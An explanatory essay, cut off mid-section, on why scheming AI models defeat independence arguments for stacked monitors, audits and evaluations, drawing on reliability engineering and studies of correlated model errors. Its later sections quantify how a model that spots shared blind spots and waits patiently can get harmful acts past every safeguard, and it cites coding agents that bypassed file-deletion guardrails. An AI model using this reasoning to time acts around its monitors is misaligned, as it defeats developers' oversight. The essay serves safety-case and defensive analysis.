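# Adversarially selected correlation: why scheming models defeat independence arguments built for random faults

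## Layered safeguards, independent faults and scheming models

Companies that build advanced AI models use monitors, audits and evaluations as safeguards to catch or prevent harmful acts by the models. No single safeguard is reliable enough, so developers use several and count on at least one working. Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful act in ten. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given act is one in a thousand.

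The combined figure is correct if the three safeguards fail independently of one another. Engineers have long made such calculations for equipment that fails by chance. The figure's meaning is much less clear when the safeguards monitor a capable agent that can influence when the harmful act takes place.

### Why developers stack safeguards

A monitor reads a model's outputs, proposed actions or written reasoning while the model works, and it can block an action or alert a person. An audit is a closer examination, often after the fact, in which people, usually with help from other models, go through records of what the model did. An evaluation tests how the model behaves in a situation the developer has constructed. These safeguards cover different things at different times, which is much of the reason to combine them. For example, a monitor may allow an action that an auditor finds suspicious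 after reading a week of logs.

A miss is a safeguard's failure to catch a harmful act in a given situation. A joint miss occurs when every safeguard misses the same act. The developer has to worry about joint misses, because a miss by one safeguard does no harm if another catches the act.

Stacking protections is called defence in depth. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, urged AI developers to adopt it from nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity, where failure has serious consequences, systems are complex and nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. They borrow their definition from the US nuclear regulator, which asks for multiple independent and redundant layers so that nobody relies exclusively on any one. They cite the Goldsboro accident of 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and released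 two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation. Ee and colleagues present the accident as a warning against relying on one layer or a handful. It also shows that multiplying the separate failure rates of the three mechanisms that failed would have given the wrong probability of losing all three, because they failed in the same accident.

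The usual picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Each layer of protection is a slice of Swiss cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on patient safety, describes holes that open and close at random and lead to harm when they happen to align. It also notes that Reason's model directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That emphasis is sensible for a hospital, because a mistake such as mislabelling a syringe isn't a deliberate attempt to get past the checks.

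### Independence and correlation

Safeguards are independent when the chance of a joint miss equals the product of their separate chances of a miss. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three separate chances:

P(joint miss) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If misses are independent, a miss by the first safeguard doesn't change the chance that the second will miss. If they are positively correlated, a miss by the first makes a miss by the second more likely, and the chance that both miss is higher than the product of their separate miss rates. The joint miss rate can't exceed that of the best safeguard, because a joint miss requires every safeguard to miss. For three safeguards that each miss one time in ten, the joint rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to one in ten. The figure of one in a thousand depends on the assumption of independence.

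The gap between independent and correlated failure widens as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they all fail together, the chance is 0.1, which is worse than using the single technique. Their techniques are mainly methods for training models to behave well, while the safeguards discussed here monitor and test them, but the same arithmetic applies.

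Current proposals for AI systems use the product rule, some stating the independence condition and others paying it little attention. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots from hostile users, has seven defensive layers. It calculates the chance that an attack passes all of them by multiplying their separate failure probabilities, on the grounds that the layers are independently designed. If each layer missed one attack in ten, that chance would be one in ten million. But independently designed layers may not fail independently, since two teams that have never met can both fail on the same hard case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes layered safeguards against unlawful acts by AI agents, is more careful. It states that the product applies only where the safeguards fail independently and that correlated failure erodes the benefit. To address this, it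 proposes separating the safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

One can measure how close real safeguards come to independence. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action may go ahead. One gate was a fixed set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that a gate should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action about 1.4% of the time. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, or seven. A pair of judges did much worse. Each missed 10.5% alone, so with independent misses both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. When one of these judges missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

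So the product rule can be nearly accurate for safeguards that work in very different ways, at least on a fixed collection of actions. Yang notes that the actions were written in advance and that no adversary adapted to the gates, and warns that a good score gives no protection against an attack aimed at the joint misses. An attacker would need to find only one of the seven actions that got past both the rules and the judge.

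### Faults and timed acts

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a forum post by OscarD (2025), gives an example of correlated failure in which a building's alarms, cameras and digital locks all share one power supply, so a power cut disables them all at once. Engineers call an event like this a common cause, and they have models for estimating how often one occurs.

If a burglar knows about the shared power supply and waits for a cut, every burglary happens during one, even though cuts are as rare as before. Multiplying the failure rates of the alarms, cameras and locks already gave the owner the wrong answer, because they share the supply. But even if the owner corrected for that and knew exactly how often the whole system is down, say one night in a thousand, that figure would be a poor guide to the chance that a burglary succeeds. It is an average over all nights, and the burglar comes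 only on nights when the system is down.

A fault is something that happens to a safeguard. The burglar's act is timed to meet one, and the safeguards need not behave any differently for the timing to work. (A burglar who cuts the power cable is doing something else again, which is tampering. A model might do that too, by disabling its own monitor for instance, but the argument about joint misses goes through without it.)

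Computer security has had a name for this difference for decades. Schneier's (2001) *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* contrasts "Murphy's computer", on which programs must survive random errors and mistakes, with "Satan's computer", Ross Anderson and Roger Needham's phrase for the machine that security engineers have to program. Methods that work for the first can be applied to the second only with considerable care.

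### Scheming

Whether an AI model belongs with the random faults or with the burglar depends on whether it schemes, a word researchers use in a narrower and a broader sense. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the narrower sense, in which a schemer is a model that understands how its developers are training it and performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that using ordinary methods to train a goal-directed model that is aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than a human would produce a schemer.

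In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) deliberately define scheming more broadly, as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The goal need not be power, and the model might form a hidden goal while working after deployment rather than acquire it in training. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, uses a still looser definition that requires only covertness and misaligned goals. One of its examples is coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files, which led to the loss of important files.

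For joint misses, the definition from Balesni and colleagues is the most useful of these. An agent's strategy matters here, but whether it was pursuing world domination or a shortcut in a coding task does not. An agent that blunders past a guardrail once has not chosen its moment, so it is much closer to a fault. A schemer, as Balesni and colleagues describe it, may cooperate under observation and pursue its real goals when the risk of detection is low or the prize is worth the risk. Waiting for an opportunity is therefore part of the definition, though whether any actual model is good at it remains a separate question. They also expect the worst cases to involve goals that persist from one interaction to the next, since a hidden aim that comes and goes would endanger only particular deployments.

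### Safety cases and enumeration arguments

Developers who want to show that a system is safe enough to use can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The developer first specifies the outcomes that would be unacceptable and then argues that deploying the system will not lead to them. For scheming, Balesni and colleagues break the risk into three factors to be multiplied:

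- the chance that the model is able to scheme;
- the chance that it will scheme, given that it is able to;
- the chance that an unacceptable outcome follows, given that it does scheme.

They doubt that anyone could put well-calibrated numbers on these factors, and offer the breakdown mainly as a way to organise the reasoning. Multiplying the factors is valid even without independence, because each is conditional on the one before.

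The problem lies in the third factor, which must measure how well the safeguards perform against a model that is already trying to get past them. A developer who instead uses a miss rate from ordinary mistakes, or from a fixed list of actions like Yang's, has implicitly assumed that schemers act at random. Balesni and colleagues recognize this and require developers who rely on control measures to have people attack those measures extensively, to show that they hold even if the model tries to subvert them.

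Such a developer also needs some reason to believe that joint misses are rare. An enumeration argument can supply one by listing the ways the safeguards could fail together and arguing against each. If two monitors learned from the same data, the developer replaces one with a model from another company. If they run on the same server, the developer moves one. If the model could collude with its monitor, the developer adds a layer of fixed rules that no model can override by persuasion. The separations in *Law at the Speed of AI* can serve as answers of this kind. Once the developer has answered every item on the list, the only joint misses left should be coincidences, and multiplying the miss rates is fair for coincidences. Dung and Mai also listed shared failure modes, including deceptive alignment, but they used their list to argue that many techniques share the same weaknesses.

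An enumeration argument is only as good as its list is complete. It also has to assume that anything not on the list is harmless coincidence, and an adversary threatens that assumption.

### Adversarial selection and the case for layers

According to the adversarial selection thesis, a scheming model can make a rare joint failure the normal result of its acts if it recognises the situations where every safeguard would miss and acts only in those. The chance of a joint miss then depends on whether such situations arise and whether the model can recognise them, and it can exceed the product of the separate miss rates.

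OscarD's post describes the same worry informally. An intelligent adversary can probe each layer and find a way through the holes, and no number of consumer-grade firewalls will stop a state-level attacker who knows of undisclosed software flaws. Against such an attacker, OscarD prefers one highly secure layer to many weak ones.

But the post also makes a decent case for layers. A layer that is unlikely to stop an attack may still delay it, give warning of it, and make it harder to carry out. If the layers are not too correlated, they can be worth having even when each has only a small chance of blocking the attack. These are good reasons to add layers against a model of limited ability. Such a model can't look up what its safeguards miss. It has to guess, a wrong guess may expose it, and every further safeguard is one more thing to guess about. If its guesses are no better than chance, it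 is in effect acting at random, and independent safeguards would catch it as often as the product rule predicts. A model with perfect knowledge of the safeguards would get through on every attempt. The dispute is over the models in between, and how much an extra layer hinders them depends on how much they can learn about the safeguards before they act.

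## How engineers model faults that occur together

Engineers learned decades ago that redundant parts fail together more often than the product rule predicts. They have two main ways to correct for this. One adds a single number, estimated from failure records, for the share of failures that the parts have in common. The other uses the fact that some situations are harder than others to derive a formula, which applies equally well to pumps and AI safeguards.

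### The beta factor

Consider a plant with two emergency shutdown channels, either of which can stop the plant on its own. The beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use widely, splits each channel's failures into two parts. A fraction β (beta) of them come from causes that disable both channels together, and the rest strike one channel at a time. If each channel fails with probability p when the plant needs it, then:

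P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so both channels fail together about once in ten thousand demands. The product rule would have given 10⁻⁶, or once in a million, so sharing one failure in ten makes the pair fail about a hundred times as often as that rule predicts.

A third channel of the same type would barely reduce the probability of system failure. It would shrink the second term, which is already tiny, but the first term would stay at 10⁻⁴ because, in the simplest form of the model, a shared cause disables every channel. Only lowering β or p would reduce the first term.

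Engineers estimate β from records of past failures. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and identified, with help from the plants' staff, which failures had a shared cause. They suggest values of β from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. The industry's handbook had used 5% to 7%, so earlier calculations may well have overstated the reliability of redundant systems.

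For a given type of equipment, some installations had no shared failures, while others had far too many. Hauge and colleagues therefore supply checklists for adjusting the average β to a particular site. An engineer goes through known causes of shared failure, such as corrosion or poor maintenance routines, judges how well the site defends against them, and raises or lowers β. A shared failure needs both a root cause and something that exposes several parts to it. Sand in a pipe, for example, can wear out two valves only if both are on that pipe. The engineer can guard against this by filtering the sand or moving one valve to another pipe.

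Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, doubts that one fraction can capture all this. Work to make each channel more reliable might mostly remove faults unique to that channel. If so, β rises as the channels improve, and an engineer who cuts p tenfold in the model but keeps β fixed will overstate the gain. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. Similarly, a developer who halves the miss rate of each of two AI monitors has not necessarily halved the rate of joint misses, because the improvement may have come on acts that the other monitor already caught.

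### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Running several copies of a program gives no protection against its bugs, since every copy has the same ones. Software engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. They hoped that teams who didn't communicate would make unrelated mistakes.

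In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar points, check them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. A program entered the experiment only if it passed 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

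Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independence would have produced only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. Being taught at the same university doesn't explain this, because every common fault in their preliminary analysis turned up at both universities.

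One of these faults shows how people working separately can make the same mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson blame a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

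The result came from one small application, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption implies, not that it never works. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

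### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five AI coding agent systems running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case test like the original one. On a million random cases, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such failures would be expected.

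Much of the overlap came from a single mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large whenever the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in agents from several companies. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

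Ron and colleagues nevertheless favour the method. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed at all. These averages slightly overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures by single programs, and two sound partners can always outvote it. Voting helped very little against the mistake that many programs shared. At the 95th percentile, where that mistake dominates, it only reduced the count from 429 failures to 419.

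A single specification might be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, the study compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, the figure was about 72%. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

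### Why hard situations produce correlation

Eckhardt and Lee used a mathematical model in 1985 to show that even perfectly independent programmers would have produced the same pattern, so the pattern does not show that the programmers in these experiments weren't independent enough. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. The model also applies directly to two safeguards, A and B.

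Let θ_A(x) be the chance that safeguard A misses a harmful act in situation x, and θ_B(x) the same for B. Let f(x) be the probability that the situation is x. The overall miss rate of A, written Q_A, is the average of θ_A over all situations:

Q_A = Σ f(x) θ_A(x)

Q_B is the corresponding average for B. Now fix the situation. Suppose that once x is known, a miss by A gives no further information about whether B misses. This is a strong form of independence, and it's the most that separate development could achieve. The chance that both miss in situation x is then θ_A(x) θ_B(x), and averaging over situations gives the overall chance of a joint miss:

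P(both miss) = Σ f(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x)

This is the average of a product, whereas the product rule uses the product of the averages, Q_A Q_B. The difference between the two is, by definition, the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which is positive when they tend to be high in the same situations and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Therefore:

P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

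In Eckhardt and Lee's original case, the two programs come from the same kind of process, so θ_A and θ_B are the same function and the covariance becomes the variance of θ. This variance is zero if every situation is equally hard and positive otherwise. So if difficulty varies at all, two such programs will fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if their programmers worked in complete isolation.

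The effect can be very large when hard situations are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of the traffic and no program ever fails on it, while the chance of failure on the other four ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A randomly chosen program then fails 0.58% of the time. The product rule gives a joint failure rate of 0.0034% for two programs, but the true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. One program's failure is strong evidence that the input was hard, so the chance that the other fails too rises to about 64%.

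The shared causes in the beta-factor model fit into the same formula, because a situation includes everything that affects whether the safeguards work. A power cut that disables two alarms is a situation in which both alarms are certain to miss. In the 1996 paper, Littlewood uses a hardware model by Hughes to illustrate the range with two emergency pumps. If conditions one time in ten are bad enough to make every pump of that type fail, and no pump fails otherwise, then each pump fails 10% of the time and so does the pair, which means the second pump adds no protection. If instead each pump has a 10% chance of failing whatever the conditions, the pair fails only 1% of the time.

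### Deliberate diversity

With two different kinds of safeguard the covariance can be negative. Suppose that half of the harmful acts a model might attempt are in computer code and half are in ordinary text, and that two safeguards each miss 10% of acts overall. The joint miss rate depends on where each of them is weak:

| | A misses (code / text) | B misses (code / text) | Covariance | Joint miss rate |
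|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak on code | 18% / 2% | 18% / 2% | +0.0064 | 1.64% |
| No weak area | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 0 | 1.00% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 18% / 2% | 2% / 18% | −0.0064 | 0.36% |

The last pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. This is the mathematical case for deliberate diversity, in which a developer has the safeguards use different methods rather than hoping that separate teams will choose different ones.

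Littlewood and colleagues accepted that forcing diversity should help on average, as long as the individual versions are equally reliable. But they saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and they suspected it might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. The covariances that Littlewood and Miller calculated from Knight and Leveson's data were positive, and their one negative example came from a rather contrived experiment. A safeguard that works very differently from the first may also be worse, and a high enough miss rate of its own can cancel the benefit of diversity.

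Yang's tests of gates for AI agents give some idea of the size of the effect in real safeguards. The covariance was about zero between the fixed rules and one language-model judge, and about +0.04 between two judges. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests why language models do badly as checks on each other when one AI system writes software and another reviews it. A model tends to write flaws that look right to it, and these will tend to look right to a reviewer with similar training. Ghanem recommends comparing the joint rate with the product of the individual rates for each pair of systems, rather than inferring independence from the organisation chart. Two companies can be legally and financially separate and still license the same model.

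### Different models, the same mistakes

Buying AI monitors from different companies is the obvious way to diversify them, but it helps less when the companies' models make the same mistakes. They often do on ordinary tasks, where no model has a reason to hide anything.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. On another set of questions, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more of the same errors, even when they came from different companies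 and had different architectures.

That finding seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models' programs had more distinctive failures. However, Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers were identical, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests. Faulty answer keys might also explain part of Kim and colleagues' result, because two excellent models would both lose marks for giving the same correct answer wherever the key was wrong.

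Studies of models acting as judges are closer to the case of monitors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. At that level, the ten carry only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges (10 / [1 + 9 × 0.21]). The dependence was stronger still among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies, which looks bad for developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families amounted to about 2.2 independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

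When a single alarm is enough to stop a harmful act, safeguards are better judged by how often every model is wrong at once than by votes or averages. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for fifteen models. A majority vote answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all fifteen were wrong on 1.6%, or about one in sixty. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would have been wrong on about one question in 33,000.

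A second model is still worth having on these numbers. It just can't justify multiplying miss rates.

### Where the situations come from

The covariance formula requires f(x), the probability of each situation. Littlewood and colleagues call this distribution the demand profile, and Ghanem calls it the operational distribution. Knight and Leveson set theirs by generating their million test cases at random. The beta-factor model has no explicit f(x), but an engineer who takes β from old maintenance records assumes that sand, corrosion and bad calibration will occur about as often as before.

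Reliability engineers know that their figures hold only for a given profile of demands. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a program's reliability can differ widely from one installation to another, and that test results predict performance in service only if the test cases arise in the same way as real demands. A developer who measures joint misses on one set of acts and then deploys the safeguards somewhere else has the same problem.

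All of this treats the profile f(x) as a fact about the surroundings. Situations where θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are both high count only in proportion to f(x). An engineer may not know f(x), and it may change from one site to the next, but the calculation assumes that it does not depend on where the safeguards are weak. That is reasonable for a reactor, since a bug shared by two protection programs doesn't make the pressure in a pipe rise. It is less obviously reasonable for a model that can choose when to act.

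## How choosing when to act turns rare joint failures into likely ones

Once a model decides when to act, f(x) no longer describes the situations in which harmful acts happen. An invented example shows how much this matters. Its two safeguards are exactly independent, so the product rule gives the right answer for any model that acts at random.

### Two independent safeguards

Suppose a model will meet 10,000 situations in which it could do something harmful. In each one, safeguard A would either certainly catch the act or certainly miss it, and the same goes for safeguard B:

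| | B would miss | B would catch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would miss | 100 (1%) | 900 (9%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| A would catch | 900 (9%) | 8,100 (81%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Total | 1,000 (10%) | 9,000 (90%) | 10,000 |

Each safeguard misses in 10% of situations. The product rule correctly predicts that both will miss in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them.

The 100 situations in which both safeguards would miss are shared blind spots. Suppose two models each act 100 times. One picks its moments at random, so on average one of its acts falls in a shared blind spot and at least one safeguard catches each of the other 99. The other model recognises the shared blind spots and acts only there, so neither safeguard catches any of its 100 acts. Selection means choosing situations according to whether the safeguards will miss.

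Both models face the same safeguards, which the developer has measured correctly. A test on a million random situations would give a joint miss rate of about 1% and no correlation. Independence limits the overlap between A's blind spots and B's to a tenth of a tenth of situations, but the overlap still exists, and its small size only means that a model that acts solely inside it has to wait longer. Real, accurately measured independence therefore gives no protection against a model that selects perfectly and can wait.

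The overlap can also arise without a shared mechanism. All 100 shared blind spots could be coincidences, where A fails for one reason and B fails for an unrelated one.

### An average and a maximum

The same point holds for any two safeguards. As before, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that A and B miss in situation x. Let a(x) be the chance that the model acts when it meets situation x. The share of its acts that take place in x is then:

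g(x) = f(x) a(x) / Σ f(y) a(y)

and the chance that an act gets past both safeguards is:

P(both miss, given that the model acts) = Σ g(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x)

If the model acts at random, a(x) is the same everywhere and cancels out, which leaves the engineers' average, Σ f(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x). If the model acts more often where θ_A(x) θ_B(x) is high, the result is higher. It can reach at most the maximum of θ_A(x) θ_B(x) over all the situations that can arise. In the example, the average is 0.01 and the maximum is 1. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham described a machine whose answers are wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". For a pair of safeguards, that moment is the situation where θ_A(x) θ_B(x) is highest.

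The average chance that A and B both miss doesn't limit how high that chance can be in a particular situation. Suppose that, unlike the pair in the table, A and B each miss at random, with a 10% chance in every situation. Their misses are still independent, and both still miss 1% of the time. But now the chance that both miss, θ_A(x) θ_B(x), is 0.01 in every situation, so the maximum equals the average and the model gains nothing by choosing when to act. A developer who has only the miss rates can't tell this pair from the pair in the table, although this pair catches 99% of a selecting model's acts and the pair in the table catches none.

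Repeating the same act in the same situation would distinguish the two pairs, because the result would vary for the pair whose failures depend on luck and never for the other. Real safeguards seem to lie somewhere between. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it should refuse. In one experiment, six defences had test-retest reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.47. A reliability of 1 would mean that repeating an attack always gave the same result, and 0 would mean that the first result didn't help predict the second. Luck therefore played a large part, but some attacks also worked more consistently than others.

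A low average joint miss rate limits how common bad situations are. If the rate under random arrival is 1%, at most 2% of situations can have a joint miss chance of 50% or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1%. In some of those rare situations, though, the joint miss chance can be as high as 100%.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the averaging formula to pairs of intrusion detection systems, which watch computers for break-ins. It notes that the mix of attacks is "under the control of attackers" and recommends measuring each system separately on each category of attack. The developer then no longer has to guess how often each category will occur, but the figure for each category is still an average. If all 100 shared blind spots belonged to one category of 1,000 situations, the joint miss rate for that category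 would be 10%. This is a much better warning than 1%, but a model that could pick out the blind spots within the category would still succeed every time.

Evaluations have a similar limit even without an adversary. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a system that behaves badly only when a trigger is present, and the trigger is rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region. If the trigger appears in a fraction ε of test cases, the chance that m random tests all lack it is (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100, there is about a 90% chance that the trigger never appears and the results look exactly like those of a safe system. Srivastava proves that no way of analysing such results can reliably estimate the risk in use. For a model that chooses when to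 act, the trigger is the shared blind spot, and the model makes it common among harmful acts by choosing to act when it is present.

### Imperfect recognition

No model is likely to recognise shared blind spots perfectly. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes a similar point about a model that behaves well in training so that it can do harm later. Such a model will probably make an occasional mistake, even if it is extremely good at telling whether it is in training.

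Suppose 100 of 10,000 situations are shared blind spots, and the model acts whenever it judges that it is in one. It recognizes 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the other 9,900 situations, or 495, for blind spots. It therefore acts 585 times and succeeds 90 times, or about 15% of the time. If it mistakes only 0.1% of the other situations for blind spots, it acts about 100 times and succeeds about 90% of the time.

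Defenders face the same problem when they try to detect intrusions. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a computer installation that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. A scheming model is in the detector's position when it searches for rare joint failures, and their rarity helps the developer.

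The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning successes per failure. Let b be the share of situations that are shared blind spots, q the share of those that the model flags, and w the share of all other situations that it wrongly flags. Then:

odds of success = [b / (1 − b)] × [q / w]

In the example, b / (1 − b) is 1/99, so the model succeeds more often than it fails only if q / w exceeds 99. If it flags 90% of shared blind spots, it must wrongly flag fewer than about 0.9% of the other situations.

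This formula also shows how much another layer helps. A third independent safeguard that misses 10% of the time cuts b from 1% to 0.1%. If the model's q stays at 90% and its w doesn't change, its success rates are:

| Other situations wrongly flagged | Success with two safeguards | Success with three safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 48% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
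| None | 100% | 100% |

The third safeguard divides the odds by about ten in every row except the last. This is nearly the full benefit the product rule predicts for a model that flags carelessly, but it makes little difference for a model whose odds fall from 90 to 1 to 9 to 1. The benefit could be larger than the table shows if a third safeguard also makes the model's flags less accurate.

Poor recognition can also deter a model from acting. At a success rate of 15%, the model fails about 5.5 times for every success, so acting is worthwhile only if it values a success at more than 5.5 times what it loses when a safeguard catches it. At 90%, acting is worthwhile if a success is worth more than a ninth of that loss. This assumes the model estimates its chances correctly. People often forget how rare the thing they are looking for is, which is the base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title. A model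 that made the same mistake would act on flags that were mostly wrong.

### Patience and the number of opportunities

A success rate per act doesn't show whether the model will ever get a chance to act. If situations arrive at random, the chance that at least one shared blind spot turns up in n of them is:

1 − (1 − b)^n

With b = 1%, this probability is about 10% for ten situations, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to forecast whether any of n queries will carry a risk above a chosen threshold. The third safeguard lowers b to 0.1%, so the model needs nearly 3,000 situations for a 95% chance. Srivastava gives 2,996 as the number of random tests an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that rare.

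The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator looking for shared blind spots, the situations every safeguard misses, and to a model waiting for one, but the model usually sees many more situations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day. Suppose a developer has ten independent safeguards that each miss a tenth of situations, so that only one situation in ten billion is a shared blind spot. At a billion situations a day, one would still arise about every ten days. The model could exploit this if each copy followed the same rule of doing its ordinary work unless it recognised a shared blind spot. It wouldn't need to remember anything between conversations or coordinate its copies.

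Jones and colleagues also studied how the worst case grows with scale. They estimated each query's chance of drawing out a given harmful behaviour, then took the highest such chance among n queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed the later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The matching quantity for two safeguards is the highest value of θ_A(x) θ_B(x) among the n situations the model has met so far. It never falls as n grows, and it approaches the overall maximum if the model meets enough situations.

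The product rule is still somewhat useful when a model has few opportunities to act. The model can succeed only where both safeguards miss. If it can't influence which situations arise, then whatever its strategy, its chance of getting any act past both safeguards in n situations is at most n times the joint miss rate under random arrival. In the example, this limit is 10% for ten situations, but it reaches 100% at 100 situations and is then useless.

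Patience can also make up for poor recognition. Missing a blind spot only delays the model, while a wrong flag may expose it, so a patient model can be strict about when it acts. The model that wrongly flags 5% of other situations acts about once in 17 situations and succeeds 15% of the time. Suppose it waits until it is much surer, flagging just 10% of shared blind spots but wrongly flagging only 0.01% of other situations. It then acts about once in 900 situations and succeeds 91% of the time. Whether a model can do this depends on whether its most confident judgements are that much more accurate.

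A plan that needs many acts is harder to complete. If one detection is enough to stop the model, a plan of ten separate acts, each with a 90% chance of going undetected, succeeds only about 35% of the time. If each act has only a 15% chance, the plan's chance of success is less than one in a hundred million.

### In what sense selected failures are correlated

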